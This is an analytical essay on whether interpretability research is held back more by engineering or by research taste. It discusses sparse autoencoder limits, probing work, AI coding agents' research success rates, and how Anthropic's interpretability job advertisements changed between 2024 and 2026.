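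Heap and colleagues found that training on ten times as much text made little difference to the results on the two model sizes where they tried it. On a one-billion-parameter model, they also trained very small autoencoders that were clearly worse at rebuilding the activations, yet the explanation scores stayed about the same. They conclude that a high average score can't show that autoencoders find something real in trained models, though they don't conclude that autoencoders find nothing real. A team that used faster software to produce more high-scoring features might therefore raise n a great deal without knowing what had happened to v.

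Comparing a method's results on a trained model with its results on a random one is an old idea, and it takes judgement to see when the comparison is needed. But the study also depended on engineering, because it used open-source software others had written for training autoencoders and scoring features. Without those tools, it would have been much harder for a small university group to run the check on so many models.

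By January 2025, many of the field's researchers were asking for better concepts as well as better tools. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) combined the views of about 30 people, including employees of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, though not everyone necessarily agreed with all of it. Batson had co-written Anthropic's recruitment notice in April 2024.

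Engineering could overcome some of the limits it lists. Autoencoders require a lot of computing, and a full set for every layer would probably require a lot compared with the original model. Their reconstructions also lose information. When OpenAI researchers replaced some of GPT-4's activations with the output of an autoencoder with 16 million features, the model predicted text only about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing. A larger autoencoder would lose less, but Sharkey and colleagues point out that an extremely large one would give every piece of data its own feature, which would make the reconstruction excellent without explaining anything.

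Other limits are harder to fix with more computing. Researchers have no satisfactory definition of a feature, and can't be sure that the features an autoencoder finds are the units in which the model works. What an autoencoder finds also depends on its training text. Autoencoders trained on general text usually lack a good feature for refusing harmful requests, while those trained on chat conversations have one. And an autoencoder describes activations but not the calculations that produced them. Sharkey and colleagues therefore called for "improved conceptual clarity beyond the idea of superposition". They added that the field can make progress with confused concepts, so researchers needn't stop experimenting until the theory is ready.

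In March 2025, Google DeepMind's team reported on an attempt to detect harmful intent in users' requests with a linear probe, a simple classifier that computes a weighted sum of its inputs. Probes that used the model's activations directly did better than probes that used an autoencoder's features, especially on kinds of request that were missing from their training data. The team cut back its basic research on autoencoders. A probe is also far easier to build than an autoencoder with millions of features, so in this case much of the extra engineering led to a worse result.

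By September 2025, Nanda thought that most small improvements to autoencoders, including some in his own papers, were no longer worth pursuing. He still recommended autoencoders for exploring a model when researchers don't know what they are looking for. He had also given up hope of completely reverse-engineering a large model, because models seem to contain a very large number of minor rules of thumb alongside some structure that people can understand. Late in 2025 his team described its new approach as "pragmatic", which meant starting with a problem that matters for safety, finding a task that measures progress on it, and trying simple methods first.

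This change of direction was a matter of taste, but it still left engineering to do. Nanda gave 80,000 Hours the example of amplifying an ethics feature in Gemini, Google's main model, much as Anthropic had amplified a Golden Gate Bridge feature. This would add very little computation, but engineers would have to change highly optimised software that many other teams rely on, and persuade those teams that the change was safe. A method that only reads the model's finished text is easier to introduce. Interpretability methods that work inside a model in everyday use therefore need engineers even when they are scientifically simple.

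Anthropic's defenders can also reply that researchers had to scale up the method to learn its limits. Nobody could have measured what GPT-4 loses without first training an autoencoder on it, and the automated scores looked reliable on a one-layer model. Anthropic also says it now uses its methods in safety audits, and those audits would justify much of the engineering. But they don't show that superposition was mainly an engineering problem, because an auditor can find some faults with an incomplete set of features. Anthropic was right in its 2024 advertisement that much larger autoencoders were within reach, but it underestimated how much would remain to be understood once it had them.

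### If AI writes the code

AI agents could make engineering less scarce relative to research taste by doing more of it. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI estimated that its agents completed 46% of the research tasks that staff gave them in October 2026 without help, up from 23% in March. The estimate covers tasks that would take a person two to four hours.

*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks on inference software. Interpretability researchers need a lot of complex inference code, as Goodfire did for its recording system, and Nanda's Gemini example would require changes to similar software. Nanda predicted in 2025 that the skills of senior engineers would be among the harder ones to automate, and OpenAI's figures fit that prediction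 so far.

These figures don't show how well agents would do at interpretability, though. OpenAI's inference software is probably more complicated than the code a researcher needs to record activations from one layer. The figures also leave out work that an engineer and an agent do together. And a 25% success rate can be useful when attempts are easy to repeat. If each attempt had an independent 25% chance, four attempts would produce at least one success 68% of the time. In practice, an agent may fail repeatedly for the same reason, and someone has to recognise the successful attempt. That is easy if bad code crashes, but much harder if it runs without errors and attaches activations to the wrong words.

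Smaller tools already take much less work to build. In one day, one of Nanda's students used GPT-5 to build a working agent that finds differences between two models. Nanda thought better coding tools explained a good part of the improvement he saw in his students within six months. Coding tools help people with good ideas but little engineering experience, who might once have needed a colleague to build these smaller tools for them.

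It is less clear how much agents improve the choice of experiments. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, OpenAI's researchers were each running more experiments than ever in August, but they also had much more computing power. High-level planning made up only a small part of the agents' work, and more than half of their successes on tasks of four to eight hours needed a person to step in at least once. The small share of planning may reflect what researchers choose to hand over, so it doesn't prove that agents lack taste. If agents acquire taste, both shortages could ease together.

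If agents improve faster at code than at research taste, the shortage will shift toward taste. In the earlier example of a ten-week project with six weeks of engineering, agents that make the engineering three times as fast would cut it to two weeks and the whole project to six, so engineering's share would fall from 60% to a third. Someone who speeds up choosing experiments and interpreting results would then be worth more than an engineer who speeds up the engineering by the same factor. On projects that require changes to inference software, where agents still fail most of the time, the engineer may well remain the better hire.

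## Whom Anthropic has sought and hired for interpretability

In its general statements, Anthropic doesn't specify what kind of engineer it means. Its job advertisements list the experience, duties and pay, and show that the company has changed its requirements more than once.

### Research engineers

The table compares four versions of the research engineer advertisement with one for a related infrastructure job on the same team. Two of the four versions are identical in the respects compared. Each version was online on the date given, but Anthropic may have written it earlier.

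| Online in | Software experience | Research background | Salary |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | "Significant" | None | $280,000–$520,000 |
| June 2025 and January 2026 | 5–10+ years | Some work on empirical AI research | $315,000–$560,000 |
| April 2026 | 5–10+ years | None | $315,000–$560,000 |
| August 2026 (infrastructure job) | Significant, with secure and scalable systems | None | $320,000–$485,000 |

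In April 2024 Anthropic wanted applicants with significant software engineering experience, familiarity with Python and a desire to learn more about interpretability. By June 2025 it was asking for 5 to 10 or more years of building software and some experience contributing to AI research projects, and it still wanted both in January 2026. By April 2026 it was asking for the same years of software experience but told applicants that "no research experience is required".

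A good programmer with no research experience would therefore have fallen short of one listed criterion in both June 2025 and January 2026, although Anthropic encouraged people to apply even if they didn't meet every criterion. Anthropic has advertised for engineers without a research background at some times but not at others, so any quotation of it doing so needs a date.

Changes in the stated duties may explain the changes in the requirements. In 2024, research engineers were to build infrastructure for experiments, design and run the experiments, develop ways to reverse-engineer a model's algorithms, and communicate the results. In January 2026, Anthropic gave research scientists the same four duties, in the same words, and added only creating and analyzing features and circuits (groups of connected features that carry out part of a model's computation).

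By April 2026 the engineer's job had narrowed and no longer included implementing and analysing experiments, which had still been first on the list of duties in January. The engineer would instead maintain the software for training and running models, find out what was slowing it down, build tools for researchers, and help turn research methods into reliable safety audits. An engineer who doesn't have to analyse experiments needs less research experience.

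In all four versions, Anthropic's example projects included Garcon, a tool that gives researchers easy access to a model's internals, and a system for collecting activations on a large scale. Until January 2026 they also included an interactive picture of attention, the mechanism by which a language model draws on earlier tokens. This project resembles the visualisation work that Olah wanted a specialist to do in 2021. By April Anthropic had replaced it with a system for changing activations while a model runs, as in Golden Gate Claude, but for safety research.

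Anthropic also explained in April 2026 why outsiders could do the job. Training a sparse autoencoder is much like training a language model, since both must run stably across thousands of chips. The team's modified inference software must meet many of the same requirements as a commercial service. The team's performance work is also similar, although engineers fix the worst delays and move on instead of "squeezing the last 0.1%". These comparisons would appeal most to people who already train or run large models elsewhere. But Anthropic listed such experience only as an advantage, so someone with eight years of experience writing payment software could have met the stated minimum.

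Olah seems to have wanted a more specialised group when he sought about ten research engineers. A Traders Union report, online by mid-June 2026, describes them as experienced machine learning infrastructure engineers with a keen interest in the most advanced models. "No research background" therefore doesn't mean no relevant experience. Someone who has kept training jobs running for ten years may never have written a paper, but is probably harder to find than a new graduate who has. A gifted graduate might have passed Jones's pull-request test in 2021 but had too few years of experience for the 2026 advertisement.

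Other conditions further limited whom Anthropic could hire. In 2024 it offered the job in San Francisco or London. By June 2025 it offered the job only in San Francisco, though it considered remote work case by case for exceptional candidates. It also wanted engineers to care about the effects of their work on society, and said on its application forms that it highly valued applicants' reasons for wanting to join. As in 2021, Anthropic's own conditions may have caused some of the shortage.

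The advertised salary range does not clearly show that the shortage was getting worse. Between April 2024 and June 2025, the bottom rose by 12.5% and the top by just under 8%. Neither had changed again by April 2026, when Anthropic was calling engineering a bottleneck. Employers usually raise pay when they can't fill a job, but with $245,000 between the bottom and the top, Anthropic could make better offers without changing the advertisement. The range also excludes shares in the company, which Anthropic described in 2024 as a major part of the package.

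### Infrastructure engineers

By August 2026 the team was also recruiting people to look after the systems that support its research. Anthropic's job listing *Software Engineer, Infrastructure, Interpretability* describes an early hire on a new infrastructure effort who would help decide its scope.

Part of the engineer's job would be to build a secure environment in which researchers can experiment directly on a model's parameters. Researchers need access to the parameters to study the model's internals, and anyone who stole those of an unreleased model could run it without Anthropic's permission. It would be safest to give almost nobody access, but researchers need to try things quickly and in ways nobody planned for. Olah was already worried about theft in 2021, when Anthropic's models were far less capable.

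The engineer would also make sure that researchers follow the rules on data as their methods move into practical use. This probably matters more as the team works on monitoring, since monitoring a deployed model requires processing what users write to it. The engineer's other duties are managing petabytes of research data, allocating chips among experiments, and building tools for researchers and for the AI agents that help them write code.

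Little of this is specific to interpretability. Hospitals also have to let analysts use sensitive records without exposing them, and large computing centres have to decide whose job runs next. An engineer from either could contribute before learning much about features or superposition, so the role fits Anthropic's claim that outsiders can help. It fits the 2024 version of the claim less well, because better security and storage would not solve superposition.

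Anthropic argued that every hour of inconvenience the engineer removes for a researcher is multiplied across the organisation. If the engineer saves 40 researchers 15 minutes each per day, the total is ten hours a day, more than the engineer is likely to work. As with Olah's similar estimate in 2021, the gain depends on what the researchers do with the extra time.

The infrastructure engineer's salary range starts $5,000 higher than the research engineer's but ends $75,000 lower. The lower maximum doesn't necessarily mean that Anthropic values infrastructure less than research. A job board's undated summary of an earlier job, *ML Infrastructure Engineer, Interpretability*, gives a range of $280,000 to $625,000, with a higher maximum than in any of the research engineer advertisements. That summary is weak evidence because it is second-hand, and the top of a range may reflect how senior a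 candidate the company would consider more than how much it values the work.

### Research scientists and equal pay

In January 2026 Anthropic was offering both research scientists and research engineers $315,000 to $560,000. It wanted scientists to have a strong record of research in any scientific field and some work on interpretability. A biologist who had repeated a published interpretability experiment could have qualified. Engineers needed some experience of AI research, but not necessarily in interpretability.

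Anthropic required scientists to know Python and told them that everyone on the team writes code, runs experiments and interprets results. It described research and engineering as "two sides of the same coin". Three months later, its list of duties for engineers no longer included running experiments, so either the team was becoming more specialised or one of the descriptions was imprecise.

Equal pay suggests that Anthropic does not treat engineering as a lesser career, which is what Jones had tried to persuade engineers of in 2021. It doesn't prove that engineers and scientists are equally scarce, though that would follow in a textbook labour market, where a company hires each kind of worker until one more would add only as much as that person costs. One more engineer would then add as much as one more scientist, and neither would be the bottleneck.

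Anthropic says it can't hire as many people as it likes at the going rate, unlike a company in an economics textbook. Suppose another engineer would add $2 million a year to the value of the team's research, another scientist would add $1 million, and each would cost $450,000. Anthropic would want more of both but would gain more from the engineer. If it couldn't find a suitable one, that difference would persist without showing up in salaries. Anthropic could offer engineers more, but it might then have to raise the pay of its current engineers or the scientists who work beside them. Many companies use a single pay scale to avoid disputes over such differences.

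Anthropic advertised for engineers and scientists at the same time, so it wanted both. The advertisements don't show the proportion of each, because a company can fill several posts with one advertisement. Anthropic's *[Expression of Interest] Research Manager, Interpretability*, also online in January 2026, confirms that the team was adding both but gives no numbers for either.

The manager notice also shows why it would be unwise to rank the team's needs by the wording of its job advertisements. In 2024 Anthropic told engineers that "few things can accelerate this progress more than great infrastructure". It told prospective managers much the same about great managers, although the team had no management vacancies at the time. Both may be valuable, but the phrase is recruiting language.

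### The people who joined

Anthropic has published less about whom it hired for interpretability than about whom it sought. In July 2023 Olah invited applications for the interpretability team and wrote that most of its members had worked in other fields, naming physics, mathematics, biology, neuroscience, data visualisation and software engineering. One member had left astronomy about a year earlier, and another had paused a PhD to join.

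Olah told readers not to let a lack of interpretability experience stop them from applying, but he asked for deep scientific or engineering experience and "some nontrivial engagement" with mechanistic interpretability. Repeating a published result or running one's own experiments would count as engagement.

These backgrounds support only part of Anthropic's claim, because they show that people could join without a career in machine learning, but four of Olah's six fields are sciences or mathematics, so many of the newcomers had probably trained as researchers. An astronomer who has spent years looking for faint signals in noisy data already knows how to design a test and when to distrust a result, skills that a software engineer may lack. Olah did not say how many people came from each field, so the list doesn't show whether the team relied more on engineers or on scientists who had learned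 to program.

Anthropic has since asked engineers for less knowledge of interpretability and more software experience than Olah did in 2023. In April 2024 an engineer needed only to want to learn about the field, and in April 2026 only to be curious about it. Anthropic was already asking for 5 to 10 or more years of software experience by September 2024, in an advertisement for an earlier infrastructure job on the team.

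A similar preference for experience has since appeared across the company. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that junior positions had become a smaller share of the technical jobs it was hiring for. Over the same period, AI agents took on much more of the work, and by August 2026 they were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Hiring managers increasingly stressed autonomy and judgement relative to technical expertise and implementation.

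The growth of agents can't easily explain why the interpretability team wanted experienced engineers as early as 2024, but it may change what those engineers do. Wilmers and colleagues found that people's attention had become the limit on what agents could usefully produce, because even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. An engineer in that position spends less time writing code and more time deciding what to build and whether to trust the result. This takes a different kind of judgement from choosing a research question, so an engineer who is an excellent judge of storage systems may have no idea which features are worth studying.

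Anthropic has also begun recruiting directly for research judgement. In a round of its Residency that closed on 22 November 2026, it offered six weeks to six months of paid research to professors in quantitative subjects, technical founders and very senior engineers. Applicants needed no background in machine learning. The company wrote that, as models improve, the ability to set a research agenda and "judge what is worth doing" is increasingly what matters most in AI research.

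Here Anthropic itself comes close to the opposing view that research taste is scarcer than engineering. But the Residency covers AI safety research in general, and the company did not say that the interpretability team had stopped needing engineers. Residents also start with problems that Anthropic's researchers have outlined, so at first they rely partly on other people's choice of questions. Anthropic was paying them at an annual rate of $350,000 to $500,000, about as much as its engineers, apparently because it believed that good judgement in one technical field carries over to another.

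### Other employers

Many people wanted to enter AI safety when Jones complained of a shortage of engineers in 2021. That year Redwood Research, a non-profit AI safety organisation, had roughly 500 applicants for 30 training places. This is compatible with Jones's complaint, since people usually apply for training because they lack some of the skills that employers want, and experienced staff can be scarce even when there are many beginners. But it suggests that lack of interest was not the main cause of the shortage, and that senior people may also have had too little time to train newcomers.

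Other laboratories have sought people with both engineering and research experience. In 2025 Google DeepMind advertised for scientists and engineers to join a new group that would use interpretability to make its models safer in everyday use. Its ideal candidate had worked in machine learning engineering and done some hands-on research on the interpretability of language models. Anthropic also asked engineers for research experience that year, though not specifically in interpretability, so the two companies' requirements were closer in 2025 than in 2026.

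OpenAI's *Researcher, Interpretability* (2026), advertised in March, called for a strong background in engineering, quantitative reasoning and the research process. The person hired would develop and carry out a research plan. Although this job is closer to Anthropic's research scientist than to its research engineer, OpenAI still wanted strong engineering skills. A researcher who can build the necessary software has less need for a specialist engineer, at least until the experiments become too large for one person to manage.

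The size of a team may explain much of the difference. A group of 50 may have enough storage problems to keep a storage specialist busy all year, but in a new group of five that person will often be idle while everyone else needs help with experiments. Anthropic's interpretability team was already unusually large for the field in 2024, so it could probably use specialists sooner than most teams. Google DeepMind has put some of its specialists in the separate engineering group that Nanda praised, so its interpretability job advertisement may understate how much the research depends on engineers with no research background.
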